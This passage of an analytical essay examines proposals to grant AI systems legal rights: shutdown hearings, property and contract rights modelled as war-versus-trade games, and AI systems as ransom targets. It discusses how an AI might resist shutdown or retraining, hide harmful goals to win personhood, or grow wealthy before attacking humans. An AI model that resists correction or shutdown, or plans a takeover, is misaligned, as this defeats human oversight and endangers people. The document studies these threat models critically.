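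Alexander and Simon propose much the same sequence. A trusted monitoring AI without personhood would watch for signs of danger and temporarily disable any system that showed them. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restore the system or keep it suspended. The system couldn't follow the hearing while switched off, so an agent it had appointed in advance would represent it. The system could appeal, and the board would have to review its case regularly.

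This answers much of Bengio and Elmoznino's legal point, because the hearing wouldn't delay the shutdown. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a training run in September 2026 without having to hold a hearing. The plan fits *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* less well, even setting aside the question of personhood. The signatories want human operators to control shutdown, whereas Alexander and Simon would give that control to a monitoring AI whose decisions people could challenge in court. An owner who wanted to suspend the grid AI just to save electricity would probably lose.

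The proposed procedure follows the ways the law already confines people. In a quarantine, the state confines people who have done nothing wrong because they may infect others, and in an emergency it can skip some of the usual protections. Involuntary commitment allows the state to confine people whose mental condition makes them dangerous, though in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) the Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence that commitment is needed. Pre-trial detention holds an accused person until a court has decided the case. Similarly, an AI that had already done serious harm would be suspended immediately and then tried under a higher burden of proof.

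That trial could end in deletion, which Alexander and Simon regard as equivalent to a death sentence and would hold to the same standards. So under their scheme the government could still use a kill-switch, at least in places that execute people, but only after a conviction for a grave crime.

The analogies make suspension look worse than it is in one respect, because people in detention live through it and lose those years of their lives. They also make it look better, because a quarantine ends when the infection has passed and a psychiatric patient may recover, but the grid AI can't change while it is switched off. It will be just as dangerous when it is switched back on, unless researchers have found a way to correct or contain it. A closer parallel may be *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), in which the Supreme Court upheld the continued confinement of sexually violent offenders because of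 what they might do in future. Alexander and Simon list the laws behind that case among several controversial precedents for confining someone based on a prediction.

Courts can also order psychiatric treatment, and the equivalent for an AI would be retraining. Alexander and Simon expect retraining to be controversial and want courts to scrutinise it closely. It might be what the AI fears most. The government could keep a copy of the old weights, but that would be little comfort to the AI if the retrained version worked against everything the original had wanted.

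### Suspension without an end

Alexander and Simon concede that a permanent suspension is equivalent to deletion, and they rely on the periodic reviews to keep suspensions from becoming permanent. For each extension, the government might have to show that no recent advance in alignment would solve the system's problem without harming its autonomy. It might also have to spend money every year on research into bringing suspended systems back.

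These are serious safeguards, but they can't guarantee that anyone will find a solution. If nobody does, the government could honestly justify every extension for fifty years, and the grid AI would never run again even though no official had decided to destroy it.

Even a temporary suspension may harm the system more than Alexander and Simon allow. They compare it to dreamless sleep and argue that the system loses no future opportunities. That may be true of an AI whose goal is to prove a theorem, provided nobody else proves it first, but not of a grid AI whose goal is to keep its region supplied this winter. After a ten-year suspension, another system would be running the grid, and the old one might have no job to return to.

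In Salib and Goldstein's model, AIs value survival because it helps them achieve their goals. An AI whose goals can wait would therefore gain a lot from a right not to be deleted, even if it could still be shut down. An AI with urgent goals might have almost as much reason to resist being shut down as being deleted.

### Getting a dangerous system to accept the switch

A court order can't shut down a system that has found a way to keep running. The grid AI's weights are in two data centres, so people would have to shut it down in both, along with any copies it had made elsewhere. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that safety researchers worry less about legal permission than about whether very capable systems will let people shut them down. They reply that a system will resist less if it can count on being restarted. They write that most security professionals would rather deal with a cooperative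 system than have to disable a resisting one in dangerous conditions.

The earlier payoffs give a rough idea of how reliable the guarantee would have to be. Suppose the AI gets 1000 by fighting, 1500 if it accepts suspension and eventually runs again, and 0 if it accepts and never runs again. It should accept only if the chance of running again is above two thirds. If each annual review gave it a 5 percent chance of release, the total chance would take 22 years to pass two thirds, and the AI would have to be indifferent to the wait.

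A credible off-switch would also make punishment more useful, because the AI would no longer assume that it would be deleted whatever it did. If the law suspended systems that surrendered and deleted only those convicted of grave harm, an AI would have a reason to surrender early. Alexander and Simon want AI persons to commit to reporting any dangerous goals they detect in themselves, and such a law would give them some incentive to do so. The incentive is weakest for an AI that already has a harmful plan and cares about carrying it out, because reporting the plan would end it.

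Such an AI might not have rights in the first place. Alexander and Simon's suggested criteria for natural personhood include a robust inclination to act morally, the ability to keep promises, reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity and perhaps sentience. They expect that a system nobody could align would probably not qualify, so it would have no right against being shut down. But it would also have no guarantee of being restarted, and they accept that it would presumably resist. The hardest cases for their scheme are a system that qualifies by hiding its goals and one whose goals change after the state has recognised it.

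## Would property and contract rights make an attack less likely?

A right that protects an AI from deletion takes from humans roughly as much as it gives the AI, so humans have a reason to revoke it. A trade, by contrast, can benefit both sides. Suppose the grid AI designs a better battery for a manufacturer and in return gets a month on the manufacturer's computers, which it uses for its own goals. Each side values what it receives more than what it gives up. Salib and Goldstein argue that private-law rights would let humans and AIs make billions of such deals, and that neither side would want to lose future deals by starting a war. Alexander and Simon suggest that advanced AIs may need rights before they can negotiate deals that benefit both sides.

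Under present law the battery deal would be nearly worthless to the AI. The manufacturer could take the design and refuse to provide the computer time, because the AI can't sue. If the manufacturer did provide it, the AI's owner could take it. The owner could also forbid the deal and threaten to delete the AI for making it.

A right to make contracts wouldn't fully protect the AI. It would also need property rights to keep what it earned, and a right to sue anyone who harmed it. Otherwise the manufacturer could lawfully offer to leave the AI's weights intact in exchange for a free battery design.

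### Why one big contract would fail

No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised never to attack each other. If AIs broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear the case, and perhaps no humans left to bring it. If humans broke it by deleting the AIs, there would be no AIs left to sue.

Courts can enforce small contracts because the courts still exist after a breach. For example, an AI with contract rights can sue a customer who hasn't paid. Each such contract gives both sides a little more to lose from a war, though none forbids one.

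Salib and Goldstein model a single trade as a game between a buyer and a seller. Without an enforceable contract, the payoffs are as follows, with the buyer's first.

| No contract | Seller delivers | Seller doesn't deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer doesn't pay** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a small prisoner's dilemma, so both sides cheat and each gets a payoff of 1. An honest trade would have given each 3, because the goods are worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

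A contract changes what each side gains by cheating, because a court makes the side that cheats pay damages, usually the agreed price. Going to court also adds legal costs.

| Enforceable contract | Seller delivers | Seller doesn't deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Buyer doesn't pay** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Now each side does better by keeping its word, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is an honest trade.

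### 1,667 trades against one war

A successful attack is worth 5000 and a single trade only 3, but Salib and Goldstein argue that the two sides can trade repeatedly and fight only one decisive war. After 1,667 honest trades, each side has earned 5001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

They combine the two games into one. In each round, each side chooses whether to trade honestly, cheat or attack. If neither attacks, they collect their payoffs from the trade and play another round. An attack ends the game. A lone attacker gets 5000 and its victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1000.

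Salib and Goldstein write that their appendix proves the result formally, but it only works through one example, with three rounds and smaller payoffs. Each side gets 4 from an honest trade and 2 from a mutual attack, while a one-sided attack gives the attacker 10. Three honest trades bring each side 12, so neither gains by attacking a partner that will keep trading. If both cheat in the first round, each can earn at most 9 by the end, which is less than 10. Attacking then looks better than trading, and both sides end up with 2.

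The example depends on the odd rule that the payoff from an attack replaces everything the attacker has earned so far. A side that has earned 8 from two trades and attacks in the third round finishes with 10. In reality, an AI that went to war would probably keep much of its earlier profit. If attackers kept all of it, attacking in the third round would add 10 and trading would add only 4, so both sides would attack. Expecting this, each would attack in the second round, and by the same reasoning in the first, before any trade had taken place.

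The problem comes from having a known last round. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote that cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. In such a game, trade can prevent an attack even if attackers keep their past profits, provided future trades are worth more than the attack. Past trades don't reduce the incentive to attack, so an AI that expected only 500 more deals would still gain by attacking, even after 10,000 profitable ones.

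### When future trades count for less

Future trades are worth less than present ones if a side is impatient, or if trade might break down because, say, a legislature repeals the AI's rights. Economists represent this with a discount factor, d, a number below 1 by which each trade counts for less than the one before it. The total value of honest trade is then:

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

This exceeds 5000 only if d is above 0.9994.

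Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model and say that adding it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true if d is high enough. At 0.9995, the total from trading passes 5000 after about 3,600 trades instead of 1,667. But at 0.999, the total can never exceed 3000, even if trading goes on forever, so attacking is always worth more.

This requirement is easier to meet when the two sides trade more often. With one trade a day, peace can last if the combined discount rate and risk of breakdown is no more than about 20 percent a year. With one trade a week, the limit is about 3 percent. If an AI saw a 25 percent chance of losing its rights within the year, that risk would be too high for peace to last even with daily trade, and a 5 percent chance would be too high with weekly trade.

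The value of a year's trade relative to the prize for winning a war matters more than the number of trades. Daily trades bring in 1095 a year, or 22 percent of the 5000 prize, so trade can continue despite an annual risk of up to about that much. If a year's trade were worth only 5 percent of the prize, the limit would be around 5 percent.

Nobody knows the real ratio of the gains from trade to the spoils of war. Billions of deals a year could be worth a lot, but the victor in an all-out war would take everything that survived, including land, power stations and chip factories. Trade would also make the world richer, giving an attacker more to seize. Salib and Goldstein let the gains from trade grow without limit but keep the prize for victory at 5000, which makes peace look more secure than it might be.

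### How sure each side must be of the other

If trade is worth more than an attack, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. V is the total value of future trade to each side. The AIs' payoff is listed first.

| | Humans trade | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs trade** | V, V | 0, 5000 |
| **AIs attack** | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

Peaceful trade is a Nash equilibrium when V is above 5000. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds a similar condition in a separate model, where peace can be an equilibrium only if the AI gains less from confrontation than from avoiding it.

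In Salib and Goldstein's game, though, mutual attack is still an equilibrium as well. The AI should therefore trade only if it thinks that humans will do so with a probability above:

1000/(V − 4000)

After exactly 1,667 undiscounted trades, V is 5001, and the AI must be 99.9 percent sure that humans will not attack. If V is 6000, it needs to be only 50 percent sure, and if V is 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Humans face the same calculation. Peace therefore first becomes possible when trade becomes worth more than attack, but two sides that distrust each other need considerably more trade to make it likely.

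Salib and Goldstein are optimistic about this because both sides prefer the trading equilibrium. They also appeal to risk dominance, a test of which equilibrium is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. Trade passes this test only if V is above 6000. Salib and Goldstein describe cooperation as risk-dominant in the appendix's three-round example, but the two equilibria are exactly tied there.

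The law can help by changing what each side expects. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AIs private-law rights while people can still control them. Humans could take everything a weak AI produces, so letting it keep a share is a sacrifice, which makes it better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise. Each completed trade adds to that evidence. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also argues that a game with one turn per player is too simple to capture relations between humans and advanced AI.

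However, a good record can be misleading. An AI that planned to attack in ten years would pay its bills until then, and a government that planned to confiscate the AI's money would do the same.

### What a war would waste

Even two sides with nothing to trade have a reason to avoid war, because fighting destroys things that both want. Salib and Goldstein adapt an example from Christopher Blattman, who studies the causes of war. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can then expect 40 percent from fighting. Both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 percent, so the AIs' share could be anything between 40 and 60 percent.

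The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides would prefer to war, and it moves when power shifts. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 75 percent, they could expect to get 60 percent of the total from a war, and humans could expect only 20 percent. The AIs would no longer accept half, but a division that gave them 70 percent would still be better for both sides than fighting.

Property and contract rights would let an AI gradually increase its share of resources by buying them. But its military strength could grow faster than its wealth, and humans might refuse to give it the extra share it could win by force. The bargaining range also shows only that some deal would be better for both sides than war. Whether they would keep that deal depends partly on the value of future trade.

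### What people could still sell

Trade can keep the peace only if people have something that AIs will keep paying for. People could at first sell resources, such as land or computer chips, but once the AIs had bought what they wanted, people would have to sell their labor.

People are still better than AIs at many physical tasks, even ordinary ones like folding laundry. Salib and Goldstein don't expect this to last very long. They put more weight on comparative advantage, which a worker has in a task if doing it means giving up less than it would for somebody else.

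In their example, Alice is a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. But Alice would lose $500 in fees by doing them herself, so she hires Betty and is $200 better off. Similarly, an AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might be better than any human at maintaining servers, but it could still hire people to do the maintenance if this freed its computers to look for primes. It might give them a vaccine formula in return.

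Alice is short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so its limit would have to be something else. If it is short of advanced chips, it can gain by hiring people, because people don't need those chips to live. But if it is short of energy, it competes with people for it. A worker needs food, heating and light, and if the AI could do the same job with less energy, it would do better to take the energy for itself. The grid AI is an uncomfortable case because it runs the supply that two million people depend on. If its private goals required a lot of electricity, every home it heated would leave less for those goals.

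Salib and Goldstein think greater ability might ease such shortages. For example, an AI short of energy might build fusion reactors and then be limited mainly by chips.

Even if people keep a comparative advantage, so that a very capable AI could still profit from trading with them, the gains may be too small to deter an attack. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty, but that would hardly stop her from stealing Betty's house if she could do so safely. If each trade brought an AI 0.3 instead of 3, it would need 16,667 undiscounted trades to match the 5000 it would gain from an attack. With one trade a day, an annual discount and risk of just over 2 percent would make attacking the better option.

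Workers would also have to keep their skills current. Salib and Goldstein note that many American workers never recovered when jobs moved to China in the early 2000s, and AI could make skills obsolete in years rather than decades. But people wouldn't have to guess which skills to learn, since AIs would advertise jobs and offer wages like any other employer. AIs might even pay to train people, as American companies invest in workers abroad. They would have a reason to as long as training a person cost less than having a machine do the job.

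### Having something to lose

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1983 that a firm can make a promise believable by putting up something valuable that it will lose if it breaks the promise. He called such a pledge a hostage. It could be a specialised factory that would be worth little if the deal collapsed.

An AI's property could serve the same purpose. Once the grid AI has money and customers, a court can take some of that money or bar it from certain kinds of business, much as a professional body can disbar a dishonest lawyer. The court can also scale the penalty to the offence. An AI that overcharges its customers might lose a week's income, and one that hacks a competitor might lose most of what it owns.

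The threat of losing property would probably deter ordinary crimes better than war. The few million dollars in the grid AI's account wouldn't deter it from an attack that could win it everything, especially since a successful attack would also get rid of the court. Its property would help mainly by letting courts punish early preparations, such as secretly buying weapons, while they could still enforce a judgment, though the money would also attract extortionists.

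If the government could confiscate the AI's savings whenever it needed money, the AI would have little reason to behave well in order to keep them. Salib and Goldstein reply that governments rarely tax foreign companies or resident non-citizens so heavily that their property becomes meaningless, even though neither group has full voting rights. Such taxes would drive away business that benefits everyone.

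This is a good reason to doubt that a government would seize everything at once, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would confiscate property gradually. A foreign company can leave, and its own government may retaliate on its behalf, but the grid AI might have nowhere to go. A government could then take 80 percent of the AI's earnings and still get its labour. The AI would be back in something like the exploitation game, where it obeys only because obeying is slightly better for it than fighting.

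### Trade and peace between people

There is evidence that trade and peace go together among humans, but no consensus. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider, which found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because countries that expect to fight each other have good reasons not to rely on each other's goods.

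Two other studies they cite come closer to showing cause and effect. Saumitra Jha (2013) found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. Present-day tensions can't have caused trade that took place long ago, so this rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. But those cities may still have differed from others in ways that encouraged both trade and tolerance.

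Jha and Moses Shayo (2019) addressed that problem with a randomised trial. They let some Israelis trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares, which made them more likely to vote for peace. Because chance decided who could trade, the result can't be due to peaceful people being more interested in the stock market. But the experiment measured votes rather than violence, and owning shares in Palestinian companies is a more distant relationship than doing business with Palestinians.

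The results support one part of Salib and Goldstein's argument, that people with an economic stake in peace are less inclined towards conflict. They are weaker evidence about AIs. An AI might one day be able to replace human labour with copies of itself, whereas neither Hindus nor Muslims in a trading city could expect to replace the other group's labour that way. An AI that acts only on calculated advantage would also respond to the size of its future profits, without the habits and friendships that may have helped to keep the peace in Indian cities.

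Even among humans, trade has failed to prevent war when the stakes were high enough. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Salib and Goldstein themselves mention the First World War as a conflict that fear of a rising power may have caused.

### Would wealth make an AI unbeatable?

The most serious objection to private-law rights is that they could let an AI fund the attack they are supposed to prevent. An AI that can earn money can buy computing power, research, weapons and political influence. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully for twenty years while growing more powerful, then attack once no one could stop it and it no longer needed anyone.

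Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI with these rights could still attack, but only if it used them to become so strong that it would lose almost nothing in a war and gain almost nothing from trade. They think both conditions would be hard to meet. To lose so little, the AI would have to win quickly and leave the world's resources intact, even though people facing defeat might wreck the chip factories out of spite. To gain so little from trade, it would need so much computing power and energy that it no longer mattered whether people did some of its work.

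Their main reply is that withholding rights is worse. In their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks almost at once, so granting rights can only prevent the war or postpone it. Postponing it could still be disastrous, because people might have had some chance of beating the AI early on but would have none once it had grown stronger.

The reply depends on how likely war is without rights, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people would have an even chance of surviving a war with the AI now, and no chance once it had grown rich. If war is certain without rights, granting them improves people's chances as long as the risk of a later attack is below 50 percent. But suppose war without rights is only 40 percent likely, perhaps because the AI would rather submit than fight. People would then have an 80 percent chance of surviving without granting rights, so granting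 them would help only if the risk of a later attack were below 20 percent. Anyone who doubts that the conflict game is a prisoner's dilemma should therefore be less convinced that wealthy AIs are the lesser danger.

Salib and Goldstein are also rather quick to dismiss the danger from AIs that people can still control. They concede that giving rights to an AI that needed only more resources to become a threat could increase the risk. But they would probably not call such an AI low-power, because it could already try to get those resources by persuading people to help it or by copying itself across the internet. This settles the matter largely by definition. An AI might fail at both and still get the resources it needed with a bank account and twenty years of legal income. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach legal duties to the rights, including limits on how AIs could use their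 wealth to gain power.

### Owning weights and compute

An AI with a bank account is still vulnerable if somebody else owns its weights or the computers it runs on. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, November 2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" under which a digital agent would own its weights and as much computing power as it needs to exist. The agent could not lose this property, and Sekatskaya compares its ownership to a human being's right to bodily integrity. Deleting the agent would be a crime. In return, it would pay taxes and be liable for the harm it caused.

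*Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also proposes letting AIs own themselves and sign contracts, but concedes that granting these rights in response to signs of misalignment "appears risky".

Sekatskaya argues that the main reason for an advanced AI to overthrow humanity is that humans can turn it off. If its existence were secure, she says, a violent takeover would be an inefficient way to get what it wanted. The AI would also depend on people to keep power grids and chip supply chains running, and other AIs would have an interest in stopping any system that tried to seize control. She also hopes AIs might come to share some human values, but she doesn't want the plan to depend on it.

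If Salib and Goldstein are right, security removes only part of the motive to attack, because an AI that owned its computers could still want everyone else's. Sekatskaya describes peace as a stable equilibrium but gives no payoffs to show when the gains from peace outweigh those from conquest.

Secure ownership could still make an AI more willing to trade peacefully. Suppose trade is worth 6000 to it, mutual war is worth 1000, and it gets nothing if humans attack while it is trading, so that it needs to be 50 percent sure that humans won't attack. If well-protected computers let it keep 800 after such an attack, it would need only a little more than a one in six chance that humans would trade peacefully too. But the protection would have to be physical as well as legal, because legal ownership would be of little use to an AI after an attack had destroyed its data centre. And if the same protection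 made the AI better at fighting a war, some or all of the benefit would disappear.

Property that nobody can take away also works poorly as security for a promise. A court could fine the AI, but it couldn't seize the weights and computers that the AI valued most. A law could address this by protecting only what the AI needs to survive and leaving the rest of its property open to fines, much as bankruptcy laws often let people keep a home or the tools of their trade.

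It would be hard to say how much computing power the AI needs. The grid AI could run slowly on a few machines, but it couldn't balance a region's electricity supply on them. Copying makes the answer matter more, because if every copy had a claim to its own computers, an AI could acquire more computers by copying itself. Sekatskaya leaves open which systems would qualify and how the law would count copies, and expects societies to extend rights gradually as both sides show they can be trusted.

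Somebody would also have to pay for building such a system. AXRP's *44* (2025), an interview with Salib, includes the question of whether companies can profitably make AIs with rights. A company that spends billions of dollars on an AI normally expects to own it and keep what it earns. If the AI owned itself from the start, the company might treat the cost of training as a loan and collect repayments from the AI's wages. But if repayments took nearly all of those wages, the AI would have little more to lose by fighting than it would as property.

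## Would legal status make an AI system a more valuable hostage?

Once the grid AI has its own money, a kidnapper can demand that money as ransom. Whether this makes the AI a better target depends on what the kidnapper threatens to do, who would lose if he did it, and what the courts would do to him.

### Three threats and who might pay

A gang could threaten to destroy the AI by wiping its weights. It could cut off the AI's electricity or computers, which stops the AI from working but leaves the weights intact. Or it could steal a copy of the weights, run the copy on its own machines and mistreat it, while the original keeps balancing the grid.

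| Threat | Who loses | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the AI | The AI, its owner or partners, its customers | Any of them, the state if there is no replacement, people who care about the AI |
| Cut off its power or computers | Two million people without heating, and the AI while it can't work | The state above all, then the AI and its partners |
| Mistreat a stolen copy | The copy, if it can suffer | People who care about the copy, the AI if it cares too, an owner who fears a leak |

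An AI system with a right to own property could pay its own ransom. If the system were recognized as a natural person, a ransom might also come from the state, which would then have some duty to protect the AI as well as the region's heating.

But legal status can also remove someone who would pay the ransom. While the grid AI is property, its owner should be willing to pay up to the cost of replacing it. If the AI owned itself, the company that built it would lose much less from its destruction. The gang might then have to seek a ransom from an AI with a few million dollars instead of a corporation with billions.

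### The extortionist's sums

A gang that only wants money can estimate what an attempt is worth:

expected gain = (chance of seizure × chance of payment × ransom) − cost − expected penalty

The expected penalty is the chance of conviction multiplied by the amount the gang would pay to avoid the sentence. The gang faces this expected penalty even if the seizure fails.

Suppose, for illustration, that a gang has a 10 percent chance of seizing the system and, if it succeeds, a 50 percent chance of getting paid. The attempt costs $0.5m, and the owner has a backup but would pay $2m to avoid the disruption of restoring it. That would be a typical ransomware payment. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) cites a survey by the security firm Sophos that put the median at $2m in 2024, up from $400,000 a year earlier. The gang's expected income is 0.1 × 0.5 × $2m, or $0.1m, so it loses $0.4m on average even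 if nobody punishes it.

But if an AI has $50m and no backup, and would give up everything it has to survive, the expected ransom is $2.5m and the gang gains $2m on average before any penalty. Seizing the AI is worthwhile unless the expected penalty exceeds $2m. A one in five chance of conviction would deter the gang if it thought the sentence worse than losing $10m.

Human-equivalent rights can raise both the ransom and the penalty, so their effect depends on which rises more. The AI in the last three rows of this table has no backup.

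| The AI's position | Ransom | Expected penalty | Gang's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, with a backup | $2m | $0.1m | −$0.5m |
| Owns $50m, but wiping it is only property damage | $50m | $0.1m | $1.9m |
| Owns $50m, and seizing it counts as kidnapping | $50m | $3m | −$1m |
| The same, but the state and supporters would add $50m | $100m | $3m | $1.5m |

At these odds, every extra $20m of ransom requires another $1m of expected penalty to offset it. The second row describes an AI that has private-law rights but no protective ones. An AI that controlled a bank account through a company would be close to this position. Bayern thinks American law may already allow such an arrangement.

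The table doesn't account for the security a rich AI could buy. If the AI spent enough on guards and encryption to cut the chance of seizure to 2 percent, the gang could expect only to break even on a $50m ransom. An AI that could commit in advance to refusing most demands would get the same result, because the gang also breaks even when the chance of payment falls to 10 percent. But it would have to convince the gang of this commitment before the attack, and it couldn't stop its friends from paying.

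A more awkward problem is that criminals can collect ransoms across borders more easily than governments can enforce penalties. If one country recognised the grid AI as a person, a gang in another country could demand the larger ransom while facing the same small risk of punishment as before.

### Wealth without protection

Salib and Goldstein use a historical example from Portugal to show the danger of having property without a right to sue for harm. Inquisitors there focused on the wealthiest Jewish merchants because they could extort the merchants' wealth by threatening an inquisition.

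The passage they quote, by the historian Pieter Emmer, describes outright confiscation rather than ransom. The Inquisition's victims had to surrender all their assets, and the Inquisition used the money to find more victims. Many merchants disappeared without a trace. In terms of the formula, the chance of seizure was high and the expected penalty was zero, because the people seizing the assets had the law on their side.

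The damage spread to people whom the Inquisition never touched. If a merchant went to prison, his creditors couldn't get their money back, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. A manufacturer might be just as reluctant to sell to the grid AI on credit if somebody could lawfully wipe the AI next week. This matters for Salib and Goldstein's larger argument that frequent trade keeps the peace.

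The comparison fits an owner or a government better than a gang. A gang commits a crime when it breaks into a data centre, regardless of who owns the weights. An owner who could still legally delete an AI after it had gained a bank account would be much closer to the inquisitor.

### What backups change

Threatening to destroy an AI system is unlikely to frighten anyone who can restore it within hours. If the grid AI's weights are in five places and the gang has an independent 10 percent chance of breaking into each, its chance of destroying all five copies is one in 100,000. The AI would still lose whatever it had learned since the last backup. If it cares only about its goals, it shouldn't mind much else, since the restored copy would pursue the same goals. Someone who had grown attached to the running system might not accept the copy as the same individual, and might still pay the ransom.

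Backups are less useful when the gang cuts off the AI's computers, because the AI then needs spare machines as well as spare weights, and the harm begins at once. *Ransomware Negotiation* notes that losses from downtime, such as missed deadlines and lost sales, can do more damage than the ransom. Downtime that left a region without heating in January almost certainly would.

Backups don't protect against a threat to mistreat a stolen copy, because that threat doesn't depend on anyone losing the original. They may even help the thief, since a gang with an independent 10 percent chance of getting into each of five sites has a 41 percent chance of getting into at least one. This makes it harder to decide where to keep the copies and who should hold them.

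The thief is in a weaker position because nobody can check whether he has deleted a file. Unlike a kidnapper who releases a human hostage, a gang can hand back the grid AI's weights and still keep a copy. Suppose an engineer would pay $10m to be certain that the mistreatment had stopped, but thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the gang would keep its word. The deal is then worth at most $2m to her, and she would have to expect another demand next month.

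Kidnappers have occasionally taken a ransom, kept the hostage and demanded more. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, describe the abduction of Cesare Casella in northern Italy in January 1988. His family paid one billion lire that August, but the kidnappers called it a first instalment, kept him and demanded two billion more. He freed himself after 743 days. Such cases were exceptional. Kidnappers released the hostage in 440 of the 654 Italian kidnappings whose outcomes Barbieri and Mete analysed, and 79 hostages died. Families therefore had some reason to believe that paying would work, whereas someone paying for a file to be deleted would not.

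### Selten's kidnapper

A victim also has to believe that the extortionist will carry out the threat. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She demands $1,000. Paying is much cheaper for Bob than losing everything, but if he refuses, Alice gains nothing by pressing the button and loses $500. So if Bob thinks that she is purely rational and that they will never meet again, he should refuse.

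Selten's *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976) addresses the same difficulty using a game between a kidnapper and a hostage's family. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends the game. The kidnapper takes a hostage and demands a ransom, D. The family offers C, which may be less. The kidnapper then either accepts the offer and releases the hostage, or kills them. Either way, the police catch him with probability q.

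A kidnapper who calculates never kills in this game. He would get no ransom, and his punishment if caught would be at least as bad. The threat works only because he might kill in anger, and Selten assumes that this is more likely the further the offer falls short of the demand:

probability of killing = a(1 − C/D)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how dangerous he is when the family offers nothing. Let W be the family's loss if the hostage dies, and X the kidnapper's loss if the police catch him after a release. His best demand is the largest one that the family will meet in full:

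D = [a/(1 + a)] × W/(1 − q)

Kidnapping is worth his while only if:

aW/(1 + a) > qX

Suppose W is $9m, a is 0.5 and the chance of capture is 25 percent. The kidnapper demands $4m, and the crime is worthwhile to him if he considers the punishment less bad than losing $12m. If the police raise the chance of capture to 50 percent, the demand rises to $6m. The family will risk a larger sum because it is now more likely to recover the ransom, which it gets back if the police catch him. The kidnapper is still worse off, since the crime is now worthwhile only if he considers the punishment less bad than losing $6m. A rise in ransom demands after a police crackdown is therefore poor evidence that the crackdown has failed.

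In this model, legal status raises W, the loss that payers would suffer, which makes the AI a more valuable hostage. It also raises X, which makes the AI more dangerous to seize. A good backup reduces W to the cost of restoring the system. The model doesn't suit stolen copies, because it assumes that the threat ends when the hostage is released.

Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on what happens to the hostage. If the police put more effort into catching killers, the kidnapper still prefers to release the hostage. But if a release makes capture more likely than a killing does, killing can become the rational choice. This is worrying for an AI hostage that kept a record of its captivity. The grid AI might remember which machines it had run on and what its captors had typed, and the gang could wipe it to destroy that evidence.

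Sentencing can create a similar incentive. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) examined Italian kidnappings between 1960 and 2012. Hostage deaths became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, bringing it closer to the penalty for murder. The trend reversed when the state later raised the penalty for murder. So a law that punished seizing an AI almost as severely as deleting it might prevent some seizures, but it could also put the AIs that were seized in greater danger.

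### Does paying lead to more kidnapping?

Paying a ransom may save one hostage but put others at risk. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tried to measure the risk to others in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They divided countries into three groups by how often each country made concessions, and used a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnapping to change abruptly at unknown dates. From 2001 to 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 percent.

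These effects are large, but the governments studied chose for themselves whether to give in. A government may be more likely to give in where terrorists are already strong, and strong groups may keep kidnapping whether or not anyone pays them. Terrorists also want publicity. The United States has long refused to make concessions, yet its citizens remained frequent targets. A group that wanted attention would find the first AI system with human-equivalent rights an attractive hostage even if everyone had pledged never to pay.

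In March 1991, Italy tried to make ransom payments impossible with a law that required the authorities to freeze the assets of kidnap victims and their close families, which magistrates had previously done at their own discretion. The law also restricted insurance against kidnapping. Kidnappings became rare, but Barbieri and Mete show that most of the fall came before the law. They count 511 kidnappings from 1974 to 1984, about 46 a year, and 102 from 1985 to 1994. In their view the law "in itself explains little". They give more weight to the political pressure that sympathy for victims put on a weak government, and to tougher policing. The drugs trade had also become a more attractive business.

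The law didn't stop families from paying, either. Sardinian kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days and cut off part of both his ears. According to The Independent's *Hostage freed*, they collected five billion lire, half of what they had demanded.

In *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012) studied how the law changed kidnapping, using 134 cases in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the hostage survived. After 1991, cases were of two kinds. Some kidnappers took whatever cash they could get within a few days, before the authorities could freeze any assets. Others held their hostages for about 200 days on average, and Detotto and colleagues suggest that families needed this time to raise money in secret. After accounting for a general trend towards longer kidnappings, they find that the law was associated with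 shorter ones. But only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law, and the quickest kidnappings may not have been reported to the police.

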